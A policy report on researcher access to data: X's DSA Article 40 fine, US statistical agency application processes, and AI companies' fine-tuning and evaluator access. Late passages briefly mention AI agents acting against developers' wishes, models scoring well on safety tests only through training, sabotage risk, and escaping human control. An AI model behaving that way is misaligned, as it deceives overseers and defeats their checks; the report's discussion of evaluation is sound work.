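Researchers can look for missing data only after a platform grants them access. X had an application form and a review process, but Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that in May 2024 it was accepting only 4.7% of researchers' applications for public data. By then, Article 40(12) of the DSA had required X to provide such data for almost nine months.

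### Conditions the law does not contain

Most large platforms ask researchers to fill in a form before they can use public data. In *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA*, Correia de Carvalho (2024) found that many of these forms added conditions of their own. Google accepted only researchers based in the EU, and TikTok only those in the EU or the US, although the DSA requires the research to concern the EU but doesn't require researchers to be based there. TikTok also asked for a literature summary for each project. YouTube, TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn required a copy of the results before publication, which some called a courtesy and others a check for personal or confidential information.

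X relied heavily on the word "solely" in Article 40(12). The article lets researchers use data solely for work that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, and X took this to mean that a project had to be directly and exclusively about those risks. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American who studies foreign influence by collecting posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X could have rejected her application because she lived in the US, because she was studying users' behavior rather than how X worked, or because some of the posts were about elections outside the EU.

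The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes how X handled researchers' applications. Three employees worked on them part-time, and X gave the Commission no indication that they knew the research field. X received 143 applications in the last weeks of 2023 and approved none before 26 January 2024. According to Marsh and Seiling, X sometimes asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It gave applicants two weeks to reply but often took more than a month itself.

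Some of this could be incompetence, but neither staffing nor privacy explains one set of refusals well. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, asked each platform for its 1,000 most-viewed posts, a request meant to be as hard as possible to refuse. Every platform refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's X Fine Isn't a Threat to Free Speech*. Such a list takes little work to produce and reveals almost nothing private.

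### What counts as data

Researchers who are granted access may still get limited data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) compared what Instagram and TikTok send to a user's device with what their research interfaces return. For a single Instagram post, the browser receives 236 pieces of information, while a researcher can get 100. For TikTok, the figures are 186 and 32. The missing data include labels for AI-made content and signs that the platform had restricted a post or shown it to fewer people. Without these, researchers can study how people behave on the platform but learn little about how the platform treats their posts.

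Delays and quotas further limit the data researchers can collect. New posts can take up to four days to reach the interfaces, so stories and live streams that vanish after 24 hours never appear there. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts can use up that quota.

Contracts also limit what researchers can do with the data they get. Under X's developer agreement, they may share material obtained under the DSA only with people in their own organisation who are needed for the research, with regulators, or where the law requires disclosure. Sharing it with a co-author at another university or a journal's reviewer would therefore be a problem. Meta offers automated access to its library of public posts through clean rooms, which are secure enclaves that let researchers export results but not individual posts. The restaurant economist works under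 a similar rule because payrolls are confidential. Public posts need less protection, although a clean room makes it easier to respect a user's decision to delete a post.

For non-public data, companies have argued over the meaning of "data", which neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined ten company submissions on the draft act, covering 15 of the 25 designated services, and the catalogues that platforms published later. Amazon and Booking.com wanted the word to cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that it should not have to create new data for researchers, for instance by building tools to record things it did not already log.

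Meta's point has some merit, since a duty to record anything a researcher can think of would have no limit. Amazon and Booking.com's reading would restrict access more. If the psychologist in Vienna asked for the written instructions that a video app gives its moderators about dieting videos, the company could reply that a document is not data. The recitals of the delegated act mention internal documentation, which should help her. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, included moderation documents and A/B tests in its catalogue, so a broader reading is evidently workable.

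### Price and legal threats

Twitter used to give academics free access to its posts through a research API. On 30 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced new prices. The free tier let users upload posts but not download any. For $100 a month, researchers could download 10,000 posts, while people publish several hundred million a day. The next tier cost $5,000 a month, and the largest started at $42,000 a month.

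By November, these prices had led researchers to stop or cancel more than a hundred projects, according to the European Commission, which calls this a conservative estimate. Some of the projects had EU grants and had been designed around the free data. Later access could not fully make up for the loss, because posts containing disinformation or hate speech often disappear within weeks.

A researcher who cannot afford the API might scrape the website instead, using software to copy what any visitor can see. X's terms of service forbade this without written permission, and X had no working process for granting it. The ban hindered research even when X did not enforce it. Researchers told the Commission that ethics boards were reluctant to approve projects that broke a platform's terms.

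Platforms have also threatened or sued people who collected data without their help. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch stopped a study in which volunteers donated data from their Instagram feeds, saying Facebook had threatened it. Facebook denied threatening to sue. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over reports about hate speech on the platform. A federal judge in California dismissed the case the next year, writing that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A small group may not be able to afford to defend itself against even a hopeless lawsuit, though a university might.

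Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that European lawmakers drafted Article 40(12) after platforms had made several prominent attacks on researchers and voluntary programs had failed.

### How good are the companies' reasons?

The Cambridge Analytica case is the best evidence companies have for restricting access. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz on Facebook that about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends. It later estimated that data on up to 87 million people, almost none of whom had seen the quiz, might have reached Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015, asked for the data to be deleted and accepted assurances that it had been.

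The Kogan case shows that an academic can misuse personal data on a huge scale, and that the company will face the consequences. It is a weaker argument against research access under proper controls, because Kogan used tools that were open to ordinary app developers. Nobody at Facebook had to approve a research project, and once he had copied the data to his own machines, Facebook could only ask for it back. In a secure enclave, he could have sold only results that a reviewer had cleared. The lesson, which the US data centers already apply, is to avoid handing out copies of data and relying on a promise not to misuse them.

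X made a similar argument about public posts. It told the European Commission that people might pose as researchers to collect information for businesses or for hostile governments seeking to manipulate an election, and that even public posts can be sensitive, especially ones that users or courts have since removed. These dangers are real, but X was selling equivalent access for $5,000 a month, and Bekavac and Palmieri conclude that the data could not plausibly be too sensitive for vetted researchers. The fee would keep out some casual snoops but would hardly stop a hostile government.

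X also invoked trade secrets, arguing that others could gain a commercial advantage by analysing public posts in bulk. This is mainly a concern about losing sales, because the posts are not secret. The argument is stronger for non-public data, such as advertising prices or the workings of a recommendation system. Even then, the company has a formal right to seek an amendment, so the regulator can change the method of access before giving up on the study.

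Platforms can fairly object to unlimited scraping on security grounds, because they cannot tell at once whether a program copying thousands of pages belongs to a sociologist or to a firm building a database of faces. According to Marsh and Seiling, the Commission's position is that eligible researchers may scrape without asking first. If a platform blocks them, they can show that they qualify and have their IP address put on an approved list. This seems a sensible way to divide the burden, provided the platform answers quickly.

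Privacy best justifies controls when the data can identify people who never chose to publish anything, as Google's search records could. But platforms have also cited privacy to defend restrictions on material they were showing to millions of people or selling to third parties. A regulator should therefore ask how a company handles the same data when a customer pays for it.

### How voluntary programs ended

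Twitter opened its free academic API in January 2021 and kept it open for about two years. By then the company had a new owner who needed revenue, and academics were using a lot of data without paying. When X announced its new API prices, it told academics it was looking at new ways to serve them. The Commission knows of no further announcement to researchers until November 2023, when X put its DSA application form online.

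CrowdTangle lasted longer. Facebook bought the tool in 2016 and let journalists and researchers use it to see which public posts were attracting the most reactions. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a reporter at The New York Times, began publishing daily lists of the best-performing links, and links from right-wing commentators often filled the lists. Facebook objected, correctly, that reactions are a poor measure of how many people see a post. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and stopped accepting new users in January 2022. Meta closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

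The replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better in some respects. It includes comments and view counts for posts, which CrowdTangle did not show. But Meta opened it only to academics and non-profit researchers, so most newsrooms lost access, including the journalists whose stories had embarrassed the company.

Neither closure followed a known leak by researchers using the tool. The first came after a change of owner, and the second after two years of bad publicity. The bad publicity does not prove that Meta closed CrowdTangle to avoid criticism, since old software is expensive to maintain and the company had built a successor. Still, a researcher planning a five-year study could have better predicted whether she would keep her access from the company's ownership and press coverage than from its privacy record.

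*X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, written by advocates for researchers in Tech Policy Press, argues that researchers can't rely on a platform's goodwill. It also claims that no platform has ever volunteered the access now required of X. That seems too strong, because Twitter once offered academics a free service that many preferred to anything available since. But Twitter could withdraw that service with a few weeks' notice.

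### The case against X

The DSA did not prevent either closure, but it did let the Commission respond to what followed. Its case against X has been slow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2023 | X's duty to give researchers public data begins |
| 12 October 2023 | The Commission asks X how it is complying |
| 9 November 2023 | X opens an application form |
| 18 December 2023 | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
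| 12 July 2024 | The Commission sends X its preliminary findings |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million |
| 16 July 2026 | The Commission accepts X's plan to comply |
| Mid-January 2027 | X must have carried out the plan, and an audit follows |

X opened its form exactly four weeks after the first letter. X said researchers could already have written to a general address for questions about EU matters, but none of the researchers the Commission interviewed knew of this option. The letter may have achieved more in a month than the formal proceedings did in the next two years, although the form did not help most people who filled it in.

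The Commission's final decision went against X on almost every point about researcher access. According to Marsh and Seiling, the Commission ruled that X could not reject people because they lived outside the EU or were not affiliated with an institution. It also ruled that X could not charge for access without offering an alternative, or use a contract to forbid eligible researchers from scraping. X won only on how long access should last. The rest of the case concerned X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive.

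Researcher access accounted for €40 million of the fine, or about $46 million, which equals about 760 years of one researcher's subscription at $5,000 a month. Restricting access was therefore a poor way to earn money from academics, but X may have found the fine acceptable if it wanted to avoid scrutiny. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the actual fine lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenue of Musk's other companies.

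In its action plan to comply with the Digital Services Act, X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping. The board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient in June 2026, particularly the arrangements for the audit. The European Commission accepted it a month later, after clarifying several points that X had to consider (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

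Bekavac and Palmieri see two weaknesses in X's commitments. X has agreed to provide "appropriate volumes of data", but nobody has defined that phrase. Its contract will no longer prohibit scraping, but X could still block scraping software. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare the data X gives researchers with what users see. If the auditor only checked that a form and a fee waiver existed, a service that returned very little data could pass. X has already replaced one auditor who wrote a critical report on its handling of systemic risks.

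On 16 February 2026, X, its parent companies and Musk challenged the fine in three cases before the EU's courts, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision. The General Court had not yet ruled when ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) appeared.

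In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding carries no fine, and a company can still respond to it or offer binding commitments. Within weeks, in November, Meta again lowered the follower threshold that kept posts from small Instagram accounts away from researchers, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

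### Researchers in court

Researchers can sue for data without waiting for the Commission to act. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit that studies elections, asked X for public data before Germany's federal election in February 2025. When it did not get the data, it sued on 4 February with the Society for Civil Rights, a German group that brings test cases. Less than 72 hours later, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide the data (Euronews, 2025).

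After a hearing, the same court lifted its order because the group had waited too long to sue, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. German courts grant urgent orders only to people who act promptly, which usually means suing within a month or two of learning about the problem. A researcher who spends too long answering a platform's questions before suing can therefore lose her right to a quick ruling.

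The group tried again before Hungary's election in April 2026, this time setting X strict deadlines. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the two organisations, describe the case in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The regional court first ruled that it had no power to hear the case, which would have left the group to sue in Ireland, where X has its European base and litigation is expensive. The appeal court reversed this on 17 February, treating the denial of data as a tort, a civil wrong for which people can sue where the harm occurs.

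Once it had jurisdiction, the court ruled that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that the group was an activist organisation. It also found the group's security measures adequate and accepted a request covering three months on either side of the election. X had to give access without a quota until 30 June.

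Alvarado Rincón and colleagues believe no court had recognised such a right before. The right's reach is uncertain, because other German courts do not have to follow the ruling and Peers points out that EU case law has not settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA. The right covers only public data.

A court order does not protect researchers from political retaliation. The US House Judiciary Committee has published documents that name European disinformation researchers, and the US government has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved with the DSA. Universities and foundations may hesitate to support a study whose staff could be named or sanctioned.

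### When the provider runs out of staff

In 2025 four US statistical agencies paused or cut access to their data, even though a statute requires the agencies to take applications through a common process and they have little reason to fear research on their data. The *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from NCSES, the federal statistical center that manages the process, gives their reasons.

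| Agency | What happened in 2025 | Reason given | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Center for Education Statistics | Stopped reviewing applications in March | Too few staff | Still paused |
| Statistics of Income Division, tax service | Postponed its yearly application window in May | Freeze on personnel work | Still paused, with projects approved in 2024 on hold |
| Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality | Stopped reviewing new applications in June | Too few staff | Planned to resume in the middle of the month |
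| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Suspended all but six datasets in July | Lack of resources | Still suspended |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics went furthest, cancelling projects that were already using the datasets it closed. It made an exception for projects using one set of records on fatal workplace injuries, which it allowed to continue until June 2026. The six datasets it kept open attract about 80% of its applications, so most new applicants may have noticed no change. But a researcher already using a closed dataset could lose years of work, despite having passed every check and followed every rule, because the agency could no longer afford to support the project.

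The tax service's statistics division brings in outside researchers through agreements normally used to lend staff between institutions, and the hiring freeze stopped it from processing those agreements. The Census Bureau makes outside researchers temporary staff, so a hiring freeze could disrupt their access too.

The statute did bring some order to the pauses. The White House budget office, which oversees the process, told agencies to notify applicants and the public of a pause and to report regularly on when they might reopen. Reviewers normally have 12 weeks to decide on an application to one agency and 24 weeks if it involves several. If an agency misses these limits, however, under the policy the budget office is supposed to work with it until it complies. Applicants can appeal a rejection, but that does little to help those whose applications haven't been reviewed.

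### What a legal duty would do for training access

A law gave Democracy Reporting International a claim it could take to court, and gave the Commission a procedure and a penalty to use against X. None of these existed when Facebook fell behind on its promises to Social Science One. But the law did not give X's reviewers the time or knowledge to read applications, or the US agencies the money to keep their datasets open. It was also too slow for many projects. X's deadline for carrying out its plan falls more than three years after its duty began.

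A law on training access would need to fund the staff who administer it. Under the DSA, the Commission already charges the largest platforms an annual fee for supervising them. AI companies could pay a similar fee, part of which would go to whichever body decides on applications. Researchers should also be able to ask a court or regulator for a temporary order in urgent cases, such as when they want to test a model before its release and cannot wait for a full investigation.

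How the law defines training access would matter as much as how it defines data. A company could offer one small model, a single training method and a short list of approved examples, and call that a fine-tuning program. The law should state which models and methods the duty covers. It should also bar providers from adding their own conditions, which the platforms did through their application forms.

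X's prices suggest a way to test an AI company's claim that access is too dangerous, which is to check whether the company already sells that access. A company that sells fine-tuning to any business with a credit card can hardly argue that the same service is too dangerous for vetted researchers. But researchers often want to do things the company forbids its customers to do, such as training a model to ignore its safeguards, and the company may have a real case for refusing those experiments.

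No law can make a company offer the same product forever, and OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning shows how soon a company can end a service. But a law could require notice and protect work in progress. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended its data on fatal injuries, it gave researchers already studying them almost a year to continue. An AI company retiring a model could similarly keep it running for teams whose experiments it had already approved.

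## How long does access take, what does it cost and how many get it?

US researchers submitted 317 applications for confidential federal data through the Standard Application Process in 2025. According to NCSES, which manages the process, agencies took an average of 53 days to review an application that needed one agency's approval and 129 days if it needed several. Both averages were within the official limits of 84 and 168 days. But review is only one stage, and an economist who needs tax records can wait more than a year for her first result.

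### What the review figures show

Researchers submitted 1,191 applications between December 2022, when the process opened, and the end of 2025. Over that period, reviews by one agency took an average of 75 days, and reviews by several agencies took 115. Reviews that also needed approval from someone outside the process, such as a state government, took an average of 196 days and are exempt from the official time limits. Reviews by one agency have become faster, while those by several have become slower.

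The faster reviews may partly reflect which agencies were still open. The 2025 total was more than a quarter below the average for the previous two years. Madray's figures in *The Standard Application Process* show that the four agencies that paused or cut access in 2025 had received 56% of applications up to September 2024. If the average review time counts only finished reviews, it also leaves out applications still waiting at a paused agency.

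Most applicants who complete the process are approved. Across all agencies, the approval rate was 76% in September 2024, down from 89% in July 2023, according to Madray. The SAP Portal has more recent figures for individual agencies. Its *National Center for Health Statistics* page lists 183 applications, of which the center had approved 71%, rejected 4% and asked for changes to 20%. It was still reviewing the rest. It had approved 95% of the 137 applications with a final decision. NCSES had approved 40 of its 42 applications, also 95%, according to the portal's *National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics* page.

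These rates make access look easier than it is. NCSES leaves withdrawn applications out of its figures, and the system automatically withdraws any application that has been inactive for six months. The figures therefore exclude researchers who give up when reviewers ask for changes, and they also exclude those whose local administrators talked them out of applying.

### From an idea to a first result

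NCSES's *Supporting Statement* estimates that the application form for NCSES data takes 60 minutes to complete. The estimate excludes writing the research proposal, which usually goes through several drafts at a census data center. The Census Bureau gives typical times for most of the later stages.

| Stage | Typical time | Part of the 53-day average? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the proposal | Not recorded | No |
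| Review by one agency | 53 days in 2025 | Yes |
| Background check | At least 3 to 4 months | No |
| Preparing outside data, if needed | About 6 weeks | No |
| Analysis | Depends on the study | No |
| Output review | About 6 weeks | No |

A new researcher who needed no outside data would spend six to seven months on the review, background check and output review alone. She can't start the background check early because the Bureau accepts the paperwork only after approving her project.

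The restaurant economist would probably wait longer, because her business records contain tax information. The University of Michigan's *MRDC FAQ* says that economic data require IRS review and that approval typically takes a year. The new Pittsburgh FSRDC's *Policies & FAQs* gives a general estimate of 6 to 12 months for proposal review.

The centers' estimates are much longer than the official average for one agency. Some of their projects involve several agencies, but the way NCSES measures the time may also contribute to the gap. NCSES treats a request for a revised version as a decision. If it stops measuring there, the average leaves out the weeks the researcher spends rewriting.

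Delays accumulated when RTI International, a research contractor, sought to link records on foreign-born scientists and engineers. America's DataHub's *Foreign Born Scientists and Engineers in the Workforce* says the common process streamlined applications, but reports delays whenever the team had to change its application. Although the team included Census Bureau staff, it had to apply as an external project. After the work began, the Bureau retired the computing platform the team had planned to use, and the secure environment had nothing comparable. Text fields such as employers' names also needed extra cleaning and approval before the team could receive them.

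Routine maintenance can also add to the wait. When the application portal moved to a new system in 2026, researchers could not start or edit applications from 26 May to 15 June, and agencies could not issue decisions, according to NCSES's *SAP Portal Transition*.

### Who pays

The price of using a data center depends mainly on where the researcher works. The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly for its data, according to its *FSRDC Network Fees* (2025). The universities and other organisations that host the centers reimburse the Bureau for the administrator and output review, and they can pass those costs on through an access fee.

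| Charge | Amount | Who avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Center access | Usually $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year | Researchers at many member institutions |
| Census Bureau or NCSES data | No direct charge | Everyone |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis data | $7,744 in the first year, then about $2,000 a year, per project | Researchers who don't use its data |
| National Center for Health Statistics data | At least $3,000 per project | Researchers who don't use its data |
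| Application for sworn status, through the health center | $1,800 | Researchers whose status is already active |
| Linking outside records on people | At least $25,000 per dataset | Researchers who bring in no such records |

The access fees come from the University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees*, which says the university's own researchers currently pay nothing. Michigan's center is also free for faculty and graduate students at two universities, and Pittsburgh's two sponsoring universities cover the fees for their own researchers. The figures for economic data are what the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) expected to charge in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. BEA charges per project, not per person, so a team can share the fee.

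A three-year restaurant study would therefore cost an economist at the University of Pennsylvania nothing in access fees, while an economist at a college outside the consortium could pay $45,000 to $60,000. This difference probably helps explain why the researchers with access to the data are still largely at prestigious institutions.

The researcher also bears the risk of delay. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) does not refund its $1,800 fee and accepts no responsibility for lost fees if an applicant can't get into a data center. However, NCHS's *Fees and Invoicing* states that in many cases its charges do not cover the full cost of the service.

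Other secure enclaves charge per user. CMS (2026), which runs Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, charges $20,000 a year for each user who needs only the statistical package SAS and $22,000 for each user with full access. A team of three would pay at least $60,000 a year.

### How platforms compare

X's $5,000-a-month subscription cost researchers $60,000 a year, three to four times the usual access fee at a research data center. X has since promised free access to researchers who qualify under the DSA.

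With platforms, however, the main uncertainty is whether researchers will get the data at all. In the 2025 survey by Coimisiún na Meán, only 27 respondents had used a platform's own access program. Two of them received all the data they requested, 16 received part of it and nine received none. The sample is small, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. Counts of approved applications can overstate access, because a researcher who gets only half the posts she needs may be unable to use them.

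| Route | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US data center, economic data | About a year for approval, according to Michigan's center | Most completed applications succeed |
| Facebook URLs dataset | About 22 months from announcement to fuller release | Data arrived, with noise and missing users |
| X, public data under the DSA | Often more than a month for X to answer a single reply | 4.7% of applications accepted as of May 2024 |
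| DSA, non-public data | Standard limit of 80 working days | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |

Economists can plan around a wait as long as a year. Michigan's center suggests that researchers with a well-developed proposal apply for funding and data access at the same time. Planning is harder when researchers don't know whether they will get access. In the Irish survey, 20% of respondents said that funding for their planned applications was still in progress or depended on getting the data.

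### Where the queues form

Much of the work at a data center falls on a few specialists. Because a center's administrator handles both proposals and results, one economist's finished tables may have to wait while the administrator works on another's draft proposal. Universities can pay for more administrators, but they can't hire more IRS staff to review proposals or more investigators to interview applicants.

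Secure seats are also limited, but distance is probably a bigger problem, since a researcher who lives in Montana can't easily use an empty seat in Pittsburgh. Georgetown's center has 12 workstations, according to Virginia Tech's *Restricted Microdata Program*, and Pittsburgh's has ten. If the other centers are about the same size, the whole network has roughly 400 seats. That seems enough for the 317 applications the system received last year, some of which were for data that researchers use elsewhere.

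In Europe, Ireland's regulator handles most of the work. Respondents to the Irish survey expected to file 448 applications for non-public data in the first six months, 71% of them for services based in Ireland. But only 49 applications reached coordinators across the EU in almost seven months, so the number of applications can't explain the delay. Hiring more staff would help only if they had the legal and technical skills to decide such difficult cases.

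### What has made access faster

The common US application replaced separate procedures at 16 agencies, so researchers no longer have to learn a new system for each agency. They can also appeal if an agency ignores the deadlines. These changes probably helped, but it's unclear from the averages how much, because the number of applications and the mix of agencies also changed.

Reusable status saves researchers time on later projects. A researcher who keeps up her annual training goes through the initial background check only once, according to the University of Utah's *Future RDC Researcher FAQ*. For a second project, she would wait about 95 days for a single-agency review and output review, compared with six to seven months the first time. A new researcher whose project also needs another agency's review can save time by applying for sworn status once the Census Bureau has approved the project.

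For projects that qualify, remote access saves travel and frees seats, but it does not shorten the review. The agencies are also considering centralising some work, including application review, background checks and output review. A shared team could move staff to wherever the queue is longest, although it would still need to know each agency's data and laws.

### How far AI moves during a review

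Confidential data usually stay useful while a researcher waits for access. Payroll records from 2019, for example, will still show what restaurants paid that year. But a frontier AI model can fall behind newer models before a researcher gets approval to experiment on it.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. The growth during a wait is therefore:

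growth = 2^(days waited / 110)

| Wait | Days | Growth in task length | A 27-hour limit becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by one agency | 53 | 1.4 times | 38 hours |
| Review by several agencies | 129 | 2.3 times | 61 hours |
| One-agency review, background check and output review | About 186 to 217 | 3.2 to 3.9 times | 87 to 106 hours |
| Approval for economic data | 365 | 10 times | 270 hours |

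The table assumes that progress continues at the same steady rate, and that reviewing a training experiment would take as long as reviewing a request for data. Progress actually comes in jumps when companies release new models, so a researcher who waits 53 days might miss no releases or two. METR's tasks also mostly involve software. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and its response to fine-tuning may hardly have changed.

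How much the delay matters depends on the research question. Betley and colleagues' study of insecure code, published in 2026, used a model that OpenAI had released in 2024, but it was still valuable because other teams could look for the same effect in newer models. Researchers comparing training methods, or trying to explain a behaviour they have already found, can often use an older model. A historian who wants help with old handwriting can use a model of any age that reads it well.

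Other questions become less useful to answer if access takes too long. If a researcher wants to know whether customers can train away the safeguards of a model now on sale, or suspects that a behaviour appears only in more capable models, a result from the previous model may give her the wrong answer. A study meant to inform a decision about releasing a model has to finish before the release, so even a 53-day review could make it useless.

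An access program could deal with this by approving an experiment instead of a named model. The researcher would develop her method on an older model during the review, then run it on the newest one available when the experiment begins. The approval could not carry over to a newer model automatically, because an experiment that was harmless on a weaker model might produce something dangerous on a stronger one. But reviewers would only have to consider what had changed between the models, which should take less time than starting again.

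The program should also vet researchers before they have a project. The Census Bureau waits until a project is approved because an outsider can get sworn status only if she needs it for approved work. An AI company has no such legal restriction and could keep a pool of vetted researchers. If vetting took as long as it does at the Bureau, this would save three to four months, which is about how long METR's measure takes to double.

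## What access do AI companies give now, and does any law require more?

In December 2026, an outside researcher can pay to query the leading closed models but has few ways to train one. A few evaluators see internal data that customers cannot buy. From January 2027, EU law will let researchers request data from OpenAI, but it gives only officials the right to examine the model itself.

### Fine-tuning for sale

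OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can train only old models, which date from April 2025. According to a customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, was available only for versions of GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, was available only for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and for fine-tuned copies of the smallest GPT-4.1 model.

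Customers had little warning before OpenAI announced that it would close its fine-tuning service. In *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a repost from OpenAI's developer forum, someone answering a customer on 22 April wrote that fine-tuning was "not being removed", although the documentation listed no GPT-5 model that customers could fine-tune. The announcement came 15 days later. Active customers got eight months' notice, but a university that had never used the service got none, because OpenAI stopped admitting new organisations on the day of the announcement.

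OpenAI gives no reason for the closure on that page. One customer guessed in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the company wanted to save money.

Researchers can keep using a model they have already trained until OpenAI retires the model it was based on. That helps them finish measuring an effect but not explain it. Betley and colleagues looked for the cause of their surprising result by training more copies on different examples. A team that notices something odd in February 2027 will be able to test its model further but not train another one for comparison.

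OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but sometimes gives only two weeks for a preview version. A decision and mediation under the DSA can take 29 weeks, about three weeks longer than six months.

Other companies' offers also depend on what they choose to sell. Google sold fine-tuning for some Gemini models through its cloud service in 2025, but Anthropic's API offered none as of March 2026, so researchers couldn't use research credits for fine-tuning there. For many training experiments, the practical alternative is a model with published weights, which may respond differently from the closed models that most people use.

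### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators get access through private agreements. In early 2026, METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes.

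Anthropic has since gone further. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

In its first major study under this arrangement, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

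METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up.

Answering that question required records and interviews, so METR did not need to train a model. A researcher studying how fine-tuning affects safeguards would need a different kind of access, and Anthropic's announcement does not suggest that she could apply for it.

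### What METR could not publish

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

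A benchmark index is one of the main pieces of evidence left in the public version. According to Bot Mutiny, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A reader with only the public evidence has less reason than METR to choose a figure of two.

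Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In October, it had said that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

The first reason is serious. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. Google's thresholds for sharing search data raised the same problem.

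METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and concluded that, on balance, the reasons Anthropic had given publicly for the redactions justified them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing more evidence about risk. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, six weeks before the assessment came out. She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" AI companies' safety claims, because the companies don't make standardised claims and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model might score well on a safety test only because training has taught it to do well on the test. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgment, which other experts can't challenge or improve without seeing the evidence.

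Readers of a restaurant study from a census data center can't see the payroll records either. But economists broadly agree on how to estimate effects on employment, and another economist can apply to use the same records to check the result. Anthropic could provide a similar check by letting a second evaluator with no ties to METR examine the redacted evidence and publish whether it agrees.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without the company's permission.

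### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Inside access can reveal things that a company's public reports leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

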